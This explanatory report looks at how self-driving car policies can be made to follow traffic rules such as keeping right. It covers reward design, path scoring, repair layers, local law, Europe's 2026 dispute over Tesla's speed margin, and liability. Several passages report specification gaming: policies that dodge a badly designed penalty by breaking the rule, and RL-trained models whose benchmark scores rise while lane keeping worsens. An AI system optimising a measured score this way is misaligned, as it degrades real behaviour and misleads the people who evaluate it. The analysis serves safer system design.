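In reinforcement learning, the policy tries out actions and learns from a reward. When Dagda and colleagues trained a policy with UK rules, an action scored +1 for each rule it satisfied, −1 for each rule it broke and 0 for each rule that did not apply. They then subtracted a penalty for departing from the human driver's action.

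On the example road, moving from 2.27 m to 1.85 m would raise the score for the half rule by 2 and the squared imitation error by 0.18 m². The move would increase the total reward unless the imitation penalty has a weight above about 11. But moving from 2.27 m to 2.0 m would not change the rule score, because both positions are illegal. The training method compares several candidate actions, and if all of them break the rule, only the imitation penalty distinguishes them. Training then moves the car back towards the human drivers' lane position.

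A reward based on the robustness value gives credit for partial improvement. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) used such a reward for three German motorway rules: keeping a safe distance, not driving faster than traffic on the left, and staying in the rightmost lane at a no-overtaking sign.

They adapted a standard method in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, learns to predict the reward that will follow from each situation. They replaced the actor with a conventional planner. Every half second, the planner generates possible paths for the next 2 s and rejects any that are physically impossible or would cause a collision. It then uses the critic's predictions to help choose from the rest.

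The critic is useful because a planner that looks only 2 s ahead cannot prepare for a breach further away than that. Suppose the example car is at 2.6 m on a one-way street that is about to become two-way. It needs to move 0.75 m to the right, which takes 2.2 s if sideways acceleration peaks at a gentle 1 m/s². With only 2 s to act, the planner has to steer harder or break the rule.

Huang and colleagues trained the critic on 100 scenes from drone recordings of German motorways, for 20,000 steps per rule. The recordings contained no no-overtaking signs, so they added one to each scene. In their example, the critic's predictions began to worsen about 70 m before the sign, compared with 50 m for a planner that checked only the immediate rule. At 90 km/h, the extra 20 m gives the car another 0.8 s. The predictions also worsened earlier when the car was in the left lane and had further to move.

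This comparison was not quite fair, because the simpler planner could detect the sign only from 50 m, while the critic received its distance from up to 100 m away. Huang and colleagues also present maps of the critic's predictions rather than a count of the rules the car broke. The critic evidently learned to anticipate the sign, but its predictions were unstable for the rule about traffic on the left, which depends most on other vehicles.

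A robustness reward for keeping right would need a cap. The value for the half rule, 1.85 − x, keeps rising as the car moves right, until it reaches the edge of the road. If the reward has weight k and the policy also minimises its squared distance from 2.27 m, the best position is 2.27 − k/2. That is 1.4 m when k = 1.74. When k = 2.74, it is 0.9 m, which puts the car's side exactly on the edge. The developer can prevent this by giving no further reward below 1.4 m.

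Policies can also learn to avoid a badly designed penalty without obeying the rule. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a reward for stopping based on distance thresholds. The car either stopped too early or, with lower thresholds, avoided the penalty and learned to break the rule. The developers replaced this reward with an imaginary vehicle for the car to stop behind. Some qualities are hard to reward at all. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, points out that fixed rules often fail to capture whether a driver gives way at the right moment, which is most of what matters when two cars meet on a narrow road.

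Training on a reward can also worsen behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares driving models before and after reinforcement learning. The reward for the models below was the first version of NAVSIM's benchmark score, which gives no weight to lane keeping or driving direction.

| Model | Benchmark score | Lane keeping | Driving direction |
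|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller version | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.993 → 0.982 |
| ReCogDrive, larger version | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.994 → 0.989 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.967 → 0.982 |

Both versions of ReCogDrive got worse at staying in lane while their scores rose. NoRD improved on every measure, perhaps because it started from a much lower level. Adding lane keeping to the score may not be enough to prevent the decline. The second version of the score includes it, and the smaller ReCogDrive's score still rose on that version, from 0.834 to 0.854. Lane keeping has so little weight that a fall of 0.058 in it lowers the overall score by about 0.007 at most.

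### Scoring paths before choosing one

Some planners choose from many possible paths. In the usual method, described in *SparseDriveV2* (2026), the developer prepares a fixed set of paths, a network scores each one for the current scene, and the car follows the path with the highest score. The score can include closeness to human driving, safety and compliance with traffic rules, but human driving is optional. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) trains its planner entirely on scores from rule-based measures.

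If the set contains paths at 0.9 m, 1.4 m, 1.9 m and 2.4 m, a score based only on human driving would select 2.4 m, the path nearest to the average of 2.27 m. If any breach of the half rule reduces the score to zero, the planner selects 1.4 m, because 1.9 m is 5 cm too far left. The planner can only choose from the paths in the set, so if none leads back from 3.2 m to 1.4 m, the car would stay out in the road after passing a parked car.

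A path can also score well while breaking a rule that the score omits. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of paths that were nearly identical on everything the first NAVSIM score measures. One path in each pair followed the route, and the other travelled an average of 8.8 m in the wrong direction. The average scores of the two groups differed by 0.00002.

The same weakness appears when a planner searches for high scores. Zhu and colleagues tested TOAD, which refines candidate paths to raise their predicted score without retraining the network. The path with the highest predicted score did better on the official score but worse on driving direction. With the second version of the score, which does penalise driving in the wrong direction, TOAD's final paths kept to the correct direction slightly more often. TOAD therefore seems able to enforce a keep-right rule if the score includes the rule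 and the network predicts the score correctly.

### Correcting the path while driving

A separate layer in the car can check the planned path and change it before the car follows it. Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, built one for German motorway and junction rules written in temporal logic. The layer finds when the planned path would break a rule, then works out the latest moment at which the car could still brake, accelerate or steer onto a lawful path. It keeps the original plan up to that moment and replaces the rest.

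Lin and colleagues tested the layer on 150 recorded scenes in which a vehicle had broken a rule.

| Rule | Repairs that succeeded | Success when replanning the whole path |
|---|---|---|
| Safe distance and speed limit together | 98.5% | 97.7% to 98.4% |
| Stopping at a stop line | 98.9% | 67.0% to 69.7% |
| Giving way at a junction | 75.0% | 32.4% to 33.3% |

A repair took 114 ms on average, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 1.3 m. The researchers also installed the layer in a Volkswagen van whose planner ignored stop lines. The van stopped at the line for about 5 s instead of the specified 3 s, because processing the sensor data slowed the computer.

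Some repairs failed because no lawful path existed from the vehicle's position. Lin and colleagues conclude that the car needs a fail-safe for such cases. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes another layer of this kind, which makes the car brake cautiously when no path passes its checks. Braking is usually a sensible response to a sudden hazard, but it does not help a car get past a parked van.

On the example road, a policy that always plans 2.27 m would need repeated correction. Such correction kept the car lawful in one of Lin and colleagues' simulations, where the planner kept producing plans that would have broken the stop-line rule. But a layer that checks only the half rule would leave the car close to 1.85 m, because any position up to that limit passes.

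*FixDrive* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of correction lacks transparency and should be "a measure of last resort", and proposes repairing the planner's own rules instead. The method picks out the critical moments from a recording of a faulty drive, and a language model uses them to write a new driving rule, at a cost of about $0.08 per violation. In tests with Baidu's Apollo system, the new rules improved compliance with traffic law and helped the car avoid collisions and reach its destination. An engineer can read such a rule before installing it, but the method needs a planner that accepts written rules, which a purely end-to-end system does not have.

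### Adapting to local law

A car that crosses a border needs to change some of its behaviour at once. One solution is to collect demonstrations in each country and give the network the country as an input. The earlier mixture of German and British drivers, which averaged 2.75 m, then separates into 1.4 m for Germany and 4.1 m for Britain. But if most drivers in a country take the middle of unmarked roads, the network will also copy that habit more accurately.

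A second solution is to give the network the rule itself. Smirnova and colleagues tested whether their retrained planner used this information by hiding the identity of the signs. Its success rate in the same 580 scenes fell from 72.8% to 15.4%, and the share in which it obeyed the sign fell from 90.3% to 28.9%. The planner had therefore learned to respond to particular rules, not just to be more cautious. Only compliance at pedestrian crossings was unaffected, since the planner could still infer what to do from the markings and the pedestrians.

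Much of what such a planner learns should transfer between countries. Smirnova and colleagues based their 34 signs on the Russian traffic code and found equivalents for 84% of them in France, 91% in Germany and 97% in the UK. Where a sign has an equivalent, a developer can change its appearance and keep the rule, but has to add any local rule that has no equivalent.

The keep-right rule usually has no sign, so the car would have to look it up from its location. It could then pass the rule to the network as a maximum lateral position, such as 1.85 m on an ordinary Californian road 5.5 m wide and 1.4 m on a similar German one. Training would also need to include different limits, each paired with correct paths, or the network could learn to ignore the number.

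Language models offer a third solution. Manas and colleagues describe a system that retrieves the traffic laws relevant to a scene and has a language model interpret them for the planner. For example, when the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, the system retrieves the local law and the model determines that the car should stop. Developers could adapt the car to a new country by replacing the collection of laws, without retraining the policy.

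Manas and colleagues warn that a language model may invent rules, misread exceptions or reach inconsistent conclusions. They consider it safer for legal experts to write each rule in a restricted form of English that software can convert into temporal logic in only one way. Where a statute gives no distance, a developer could, before releasing the car, use the model to search court rulings and ask a lawyer to check the resulting figure, so that the car would need only that figure on the road.

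### Drawing a line on the map or the road

If a policy keeps right wherever it detects a centre line, the developer may be able to supply a virtual one, which exists in the car's map but not on the road. *Data Driven Rule Books* (Censi, Slutskyy and colleagues, 2021), a patent application from the self-driving company Motional, allows for this by including lanes without markings in its definition of a lane. These lanes may follow physical features such as rocks and trees.

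Lin and colleagues' repair layer relies on mapped lane boundaries, so a virtual line at 2.75 m on the example road would give it two lanes to work with. The line might also help a network that has learned to respond to painted lines, as the Tesla in Illinois seemed to do. A developer could test this cheaply by adding virtual lines in a simulator.

If the map places the line 40 cm too far left, a car that uses all of its lane will be 40 cm over the true middle of the road, while a car that aims for 1.4 m will still be in its own half. The developer also has to mark the line as crossable, or the car will treat a parked vehicle as blocking the road completely.

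Road authorities can paint a real line, which helps every car and needs no map. But it may do little to improve future demonstrations, because human drivers moved over only slightly in the experiments that Davidse and colleagues reviewed. A new centre line can even relax the legal duty. On a Californian mountain road, it removes the edge rule and leaves drivers with only the half rule.

### Pedestrians and parked vans

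A car that keeps right too strictly can become dangerous. With its centre 1.4 m from the right edge of the example road, it would brush against a pedestrian walking in the outer half metre. At 1.85 m, the furthest left that the half rule allows, the gap is only 45 cm. Leaving a full metre requires 2.4 m. A hard constraint at 1.85 m rules that out, so the car can only squeeze past or follow the pedestrian at walking pace.

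A parked van creates a worse problem. If the van is 2 m wide and stands against the right edge, human drivers who leave half a metre pass it with their car centred 3.4 m from that edge. The earlier squared penalty has no exception for obstructions, so it pulls that position back towards 1.85 m.

| Penalty weight λ | Learned position beside the van | Gap to the van |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 m | 0.5 m |
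| 0.25 | 3.09 m | 0.19 m |
| 1 | 2.63 m | None (28 cm overlap) |
| 9 | 2.01 m | None (90 cm overlap) |

A penalty strong enough to fix the car's position on an empty road would therefore steer it into the van. In practice, a collision check should stop the car first, and it would then wait until somebody moved the van.

The developer can prevent this by switching off the penalty when something stationary blocks the right half and nothing is coming the other way. Manas and colleagues describe a framework that stores each rule with its exceptions in layers above it, so it can record whether a manoeuvre was an unjustified breach or a permitted exception. The exception has to distinguish a parked van from one waiting in a queue, because a car that pulled out to pass the queue could meet oncoming traffic with no room to pull back in.

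Data from human drivers is still useful when an exception allows the car to leave its half of the road. Motional's patent application proposes recording how people drive past stationary vehicles and building a model of that manoeuvre for the car to use. A developer could apply such a model only when the traffic rules permit the car to leave its half. The policy would then learn from people how to pass a van without also learning to stay in the middle afterwards.

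Ranking rules by priority helps a planner deal with obstacles that nobody listed. Hajieghrary and colleagues divide their rules into four levels, with safety first, then traffic law, comfort and efficiency. Breaking a higher-level rule carries a much larger penalty, so the planner usually gives up comfort or speed before it breaks the law. But it adds all the penalties together, so a large enough gain at a lower level can still outweigh a small breach at a higher one, which a strict rulebook would not allow. Every tenth of a second, the planner records how far it has relaxed each rule, so an engineer can check afterwards.

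### Testing the car again

After any of these changes, the developer has to repeat the tests that found the original gap and add tests for situations where the car should not keep to its usual position. On unmarked roads, these include parked vans, pedestrians, cyclists, left turns, one-way streets and roads too narrow for two cars. Running the old and new versions through the same scenes makes it easier to see what the change has broken.

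Some tests should measure behaviour that the reward or score leaves out, because Zhu and colleagues found that a decline there can go unnoticed. They also found that some improvements reversed when they changed how the simulator turned a planned path into motion. Developers should therefore test the new policy with the steering and speed control that the real car uses.

Tests that reward driving like a human can make a successful fix look like a failure. Hajieghrary and colleagues' planner nearly matched the recorded drivers on the safety and traffic rules, but scored 10.1 percentage points lower than they did on two measures of how closely it followed their path. If a repaired car drives at 1.4 m and a human driver at 2.6 m, a similarity test would count the whole 1.2 m difference as an error.

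If the car has a correcting layer, the developer should also test the policy with the layer switched off. Otherwise, an update could make the policy steer towards the middle of the road five times as often without changing the car's final position, and nobody would notice until the layer failed to find a lawful path.

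## When law and common practice conflict, which should the car follow?

When the speed limit is 50 km/h and traffic moves at 55 km/h, a self-driving car can't both obey the law and keep pace. A developer can train it to do either, so somebody has to choose. European governments spent much of 2026 arguing about this choice because of a speed setting in Tesla's supervised system. Their arguments and earlier work by British law reformers suggest four possible answers.

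### Four positions

The strictest position is that a car should obey the written law unless doing so would cause harm. The Swedish Transport Administration and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, hold roughly this view on speed limits. One argument for it is that legislators have already weighed convenience against danger, and carmakers have no mandate to weigh them again. Another is that allowing speeding in software has wider effects than one driver's decision to speed, because it applies to every car that uses the setting. Some traffic codes already include the exception for harm. Prakken points out that the Dutch ban on causing danger overrides the specific rules, so a car may cross the middle of the road to avoid a child but not to save time.

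Tesla and the German transport ministry accept departures from the law within limits. A car much slower than the vehicles around it tends to be tailgated and overtaken, and police often tolerate slight speeding by human drivers. These limits matter because if most cars on a road set their speed by the others, nothing keeps that speed from rising.

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must write safety principles for self-driving vehicles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than average driving, which a policy trained on ordinary recordings will resemble. British courts already apply a similar test when they decide whether a person drove carelessly, and it can be used in situations that no specific rule covers. But to be authorised, a vehicle must be able to travel "legally" as well as safely,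 where "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

A legislature could also write explicit exceptions for automated vehicles into the law. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, considered this in a joint review from 2018 to 2022. They asked whether the law should let an automated vehicle mount the pavement to make way for an ambulance, exceed the speed limit within the margins that police tolerate, or edge forward through pedestrians who block its path. Police and prosecutors can excuse a human driver after the fact, but a developer has to program the leeway in advance, and an explicit exception at least makes that decision public. The commissions doubted that anyone could write precise rules for every situation, and favoured a forum where developers and regulators would work out how road rules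 apply to self-driving vehicles.

### The unmarked road, with and without a crest

The four positions differ less on the 5.5 m example road than on speed. The road includes a long straight, where drivers see each other from 300 m apart, and the blind crest, where two drivers at 60 km/h first see each other at 60 m.

Under the strict view, the car keeps right in both places, at about 1.4 m in Germany and anywhere up to 1.85 m on an ordinary Californian road.

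A rule that allows a bounded departure needs to specify when the car may depart as well as how far. Suppose a car at 2.6 m must always be able to return to 1.4 m before it meets anyone. If its sideways acceleration peaks at a gentle 1 m/s², the move takes 2.7 s, and the computer's reaction time of 0.3 s brings the total to 3 s. Two cars approaching each other at 60 km/h close a gap of 100 m in that time. A regulator could therefore allow the car to use the middle of the road only where it can see well over 100 m ahead, which would include the straight but not the crest.

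A careful and competent driver would keep to the proper side at the crest and slow down. The British standard is harder to apply on the straight. The Highway Code says that drivers "should" keep left, except to overtake, turn right or pass parked vehicles and pedestrians. The word "should" marks this as advice, although a court can consider a breach when deciding who was at fault. A careful driver probably keeps left on the straight too, but the standard does not specify a distance in metres for a developer to use.

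| Position | Long straight, 300 m of view | Blind crest, 60 m of view |
|---|---|---|
| Written law, except to avoid harm | Keep right | Keep right |
| Bounded departures | Middle allowed while the view is long enough | Keep right |
| Careful and competent driver | Probably keep right, with some latitude | Keep right and slow down |
| Law with exceptions for machines | Depends on the exception | Keep right, if the exception covers crests |

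Nobody defends driving in the middle over a blind crest. The positions differ only on the straight, where leaving the right side adds little danger but also gains the car very little. Keeping to 1.4 m takes no extra time and makes it easier for others to overtake. A car that uses the middle whenever the view is long enough also has to judge the view correctly every time. For lateral position on an open road, following the law strictly therefore seems best.

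Following the law works less well beside a parked car, where a literal reading of California's half rule would leave the autonomous car stuck. Legislators could solve this by adding an exception for obstructions, as New York has. The exception need not be limited to autonomous cars, since human drivers would benefit from it too. One drawback of a rule only for autonomous cars is that oncoming drivers may not know which cars it applies to.

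The careful-driver standard is most useful for cases that no list covers, but average safety figures cannot show whether a car meets it on a particular kind of road. Tesla reports that on local access roads in 2025, its supervised system had 0.60 serious collisions per million miles in North America. People driving Teslas with active safety features had 1.00 there and 0.62 in Europe. These rates do not measure where on the road the cars were.

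A safe record also doesn't show that a car obeys the law. Tesla reports no safety-critical events in its tests on fixed European routes, but safety drivers intervened in 191 of 2,707 tests at stop signs and 95 of 1,329 tests of staying out of bus lanes. These failure rates, about 7% each, are among the highest in the results. Both tests mainly concern a legal rule, which a car can break without endangering anyone at the time.

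### The European dispute over speed

When the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's system in April 2026, drivers could set it to go up to 50% above the speed limit it detected. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, explained in its assessment that the car would treat this setting as a ceiling and keep adapting to the situation, rather than hold the higher speed continuously as cruise control does. On Finnish motorways it could not exceed the national maximum of 120 km/h.

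The size of the margin makes a large difference to safety. With a reaction time of 1 s and hard braking at 7 m/s², stopping distances are:

| Detected limit | At the limit | 10% over | 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 13 m | 15 m | 24 m |
| 50 km/h | 28 m | 32 m | 52 m |
| 80 km/h | 57 m | 67 m | 113 m |

Traficom reports two justifications for the setting. The first is that the driver needs some flexibility when the system misreads the limit and would otherwise travel too slowly. Tesla also argues that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic where other drivers ignore it. A commentary in Electrek likewise argues that nobody wants an automated car to drive at exactly 50 while everyone else does 60.

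The argument about misread limits is weak, because a percentage is a poor way to correct them. If the car reads 30 km/h where the limit is 50 km/h, it needs to go 67% faster, and even the original setting would only have raised its speed to 45 km/h. If it reads 50 km/h where the limit is 30 km/h, any positive offset makes the error worse. The traffic-flow argument is better, but it supports a margin of a few kilometres per hour better than one of 50%.

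Tesla has a separate function for uncertain speed limits, which adjusts the car's maximum speed to the surrounding traffic. In the European samples that Tesla submitted, the car rarely drove faster than the surrounding traffic. But every sample had to include another vehicle ahead or behind, travelling in the same direction. A car behind another vehicle cannot stay faster than it for long, regardless of its software. The study also provides no evidence about speed on an empty road.

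The Swedish Transport Administration objected to Tesla's FSD system in a letter dated 30 April to the EU committee that handles vehicle approvals. According to GoAuto's *Sweden opposes Tesla FSD technology* (2026), it recommended rejecting the system unless Tesla removed the speed setting. It warned that letting automated systems exceed legal limits could undermine road safety and the legal framework for vehicle automation. Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026) quotes the letter's concern about systems that "systematically" exceed the limits. That word is central to the Swedish argument because it separates these systems from ordinary cruise control. A driver can also set cruise control too high, but has to do so deliberately and then manage the speed on every road.

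Traficom was also concerned about deliberate speeding. Its senior specialist, Jukka Juhola, said that speeding is very common in Finland and might become so with this system too. The agency also considered whether a driver's settings could make the car drive exceptionally fast for its surroundings, and noted that a system based on deep learning may struggle with situations it was not trained for. Even so, its overall view was positive. It observed that the system often made safer decisions than a human driver and could reduce accidents caused by human error.

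In September, ETSC (2026) argued that the speed setting breaches UN and EU rules, and asked governments to reject both the setting and the function that adapts to traffic. In April, in *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC had asked RDW for evidence of safety benefits beyond those of the crash-avoidance technology that EU cars must already have. It also asked how RDW had verified equivalent safety in countries with different roads and traffic.

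Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, held talks with Tesla in September and agreed to a compromise speed margin of 10%, Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*. The ministry accepted that driving slightly over the limit can sometimes help traffic flow. Tesla also offered to rename the system Tesla Assisted Driving to make clear that the driver remains responsible. On 3 November, the Dutch regulator RDW announced that it had approved the cut from 50% to 10%, which Tesla had requested, according to Afonso (2026) in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. Finland's Traficom recognised the Dutch approval a week later, EconoTimes reports in *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026).

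The smaller margin is a reasonable compromise when the car has read the limit correctly. In a 30 km/h zone, it adds only 2 m to the stopping distance, instead of 11 m. But the margin applies to the detected limit, so the cap doesn't prevent speeding caused by a misread limit. If the car reads 50 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, as the Belgian testers often found, a 10% margin allows 55 km/h, which is 83% above the legal limit. The misreading adds more speed than the margin the governments spent months negotiating.

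Approval also does not change the speed limit, because European vehicle rules govern what a manufacturer may sell. National traffic law determines how fast a person may drive, so a driver who uses the full 10% is still speeding.

The EU-wide vote had not taken place by 5 December 2026. Traficom had expected it in October, but The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported in late November that the committee would meet on 15 December. Approval requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France, one of the most vocal critics, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). A rejection would invalidate the approvals already granted by the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other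 countries. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that the European Commission has confirmed Tesla must make further safety changes before EU-wide approval.

The vote matters to other manufacturers too. If the Commission authorises the exemptions, Traficom says, it must then adapt the general rules to the new technology. That would take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the technology. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) urged the Commission in a letter to make such policy decisions openly and transparently.

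### Why a cap on speed does not work for lateral position

The speed dispute was comparatively easy to settle because the margin was a number that officials could read, argue about and ask Tesla to change. Seven months after the first approval, the maximum had fallen from 50% to 10%.

A learned lateral position has no such setting. Tesla describes the car's path as the result of "continuous probabilistic optimization", and that description includes no distance from the edge of the road. If the car drives at 2.6 m and a regulator wants 1.4 m, Tesla cannot simply change a number. It would have to retrain the network or add a rule or correcting layer, and then test whether the position had changed on roads it had not used in training.

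According to Traficom's assessment, some of the exemptions in the Dutch approval exist because current legislation does not fully apply to an end-to-end system, which works as a single entity instead of as separate functions side by side. An inspector can test a lane-keeping function on its own and look up its settings, but in an end-to-end system the same network may be keeping the car in position, avoiding a pedestrian and preparing for a turn.

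Traficom also mentions as a strength that the system "does not even need to identify lane markings in order to operate". This is useful on a snow-covered Finnish road, but it also removes an accidental safeguard. The steering functions that UDV examined could not be activated on rural roads without markings, so the human driver chose the lateral position there. Tesla's system can choose the position itself on such roads, where compliance with a rule about staying in lane may be impossible to measure.

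A regulator can still set a limit on how the car drives. It could require the car to stay in its own half on 99% of unmarked roads unless an exception applies, and measure its position with a camera or a roadside sensor. The car would have to drive about 300 different roads without a breach to support that figure, by the calculation in the section on finding gaps. Road testing is slower than checking a setting, but it also works for a system that nobody can interpret.

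Manufacturers can remove even the speed setting. The Electrek commentary criticises version 14 of Tesla's software, released in October 2025, for replacing the driver's chosen speed margin with driving profiles named Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. European drivers kept a numerical margin, and the version RDW approved leaves out Mad Max. A profile that changes several aspects of driving at once is harder to cap than a percentage, so a regulator that wants a numerical margin may have to require it.

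The case for matching other drivers is also much weaker for lateral position than for speed. Matching the speed of traffic reduces the difference in speed between a car and the vehicles around it, but a car that matches the position of oncoming drivers who use the middle moves into their path. Suppose a regulator allowed cars to exceed the lateral limit of 1.85 m by 10%, as it might with speed. Two oncoming cars could then collide while both were within the allowance. Each could be at about 2.04 m, which is 18.5 cm over the middle, so they would overlap by 37 cm.

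### Who answers for a breach?

Governments approving Tesla's system have left the supervising driver responsible for any breach of traffic law. Estonia's approval kept legal responsibility "firmly with the driver", according to Estonian World's *Estonia approves Tesla’s self-driving system for its roads*. Traficom says the system manages risk primarily through the driver's monitoring and intervention.

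On the long straight, this arrangement is reasonable. A driver who sees an oncoming car 300 m away has 9 s to notice that the Tesla is in the middle and steer right. At the blind crest, the driver has 1.8 s. Traficom points out that a driver whose hands are off the wheel must first reach for it before taking over, and it may be turning. If the driver takes 1 s to react and 0.5 s to grip the wheel, 0.3 s remains. In that time, with a peak sideways acceleration of 2 m/s², the car can move 3 cm, but if both cars are at 2.6 m, they overlap by 1.5 m.

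The driver could have prevented this collision only by taking over before the crest, when the road ahead looked empty. Traficom says drivers must be able to anticipate the system's mistakes. It was particularly concerned about overtaking on Finnish main roads, where bends and hills can hide oncoming traffic. The system overtakes on such roads, although Tesla's manual warns that it does not work optimally on very winding ones.

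Drivers find it harder to anticipate mistakes as the system improves, because someone who has driven over hundreds of crests without incident has less reason to expect trouble at the next one. ETSC's questions to RDW mention two fatal American crashes in which investigators found that overreliance on an assistance system had contributed. The law can still hold the driver responsible in such a case, but fining the driver will not correct the software in other cars.

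In a driverless car, responsibility has to fall on a company. The British Act requires every authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. Regulators can fine that company or suspend the authorisation. The user-in-charge, a person in the car who may have to take over, is immune from prosecution for how the car drives while the system is in control.

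California took longer to deal with ordinary traffic offences. Its ticketing rules were written for human drivers, so when police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue its manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the permits for driverless cars, can use the notice when deciding whether to investigate or restrict a company, but the notice is not a fine. The driver of a supervised Tesla still gets an ordinary ticket, because the law treats that person as the one driving.

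To decide who pays when someone gets hurt, William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, propose treating the computer as a driver that owes other road users a duty of care. If it drove less carefully than a reasonable person would, its manufacturer would be liable for the harm, as a negligent human driver would be. The injured person would not have to prove that the software's design was defective, which could require expensive experts and might be almost impossible with a large neural network.

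At the blind crest, their proposal clearly makes the manufacturer liable, whatever most drivers on that road do, because a reasonable driver would not have been in the middle. On the long straight, it applies only if somebody gets hurt, because a negligence claim requires harm. A car could drive illegally on thousands of empty roads before a court considered its lane position. California's notices can also apply to breaches that cause no harm, so the two approaches complement each other.

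### What a notice can teach a developer

A notice gives the developer the place, time and alleged offence, and a driverless car should have a recording of what happened. The most useful first step is to compare the notice with the log of the car's rule monitor, if it has one.

| Monitor's record | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Breach | The developer could have found the problem without the police |
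| No breach | The formula, the car's perception or the officer was wrong |
| Not checked | The monitor lacks the rule |

The developer can then search the whole fleet's logs for similar situations. After one notice for driving in the middle of an unmarked road, the search might find thousands of other unreported drives in which the car did the same. Several notices from one street might instead have a local cause, such as a map error.

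The number of notices is a poor guide to the number of breaches. Suppose a fleet runs 100 red lights a month, of which officers report one in 100, and drives illegally in the middle of unmarked roads 50,000 times a month, of which officers report one in 100,000. The developer would receive one notice a month about red lights and one every two months about driving in the middle of the road, although the second breach is 500 times as common. Police patrol busy junctions more than quiet lanes, and an officer who usually drives in the middle of an unmarked road may not see anything to report.

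Drivers' reports have a similar bias, but they can cover roads that police rarely visit. France has asked Tesla to monitor the system closely in France and to respond promptly to drivers' feedback. That will help most with faults that annoy or frighten people, such as sudden braking, and much less with a smooth drive down the middle of an empty road.

A mistaken notice can be useful too. If an officer reports a car for crossing the middle of the road and the recording shows a fallen branch on the right, the developer can check that the formula has an exception for branches and that the car would have given way to oncoming traffic. The developer can then use the recording to test the next version of the software.
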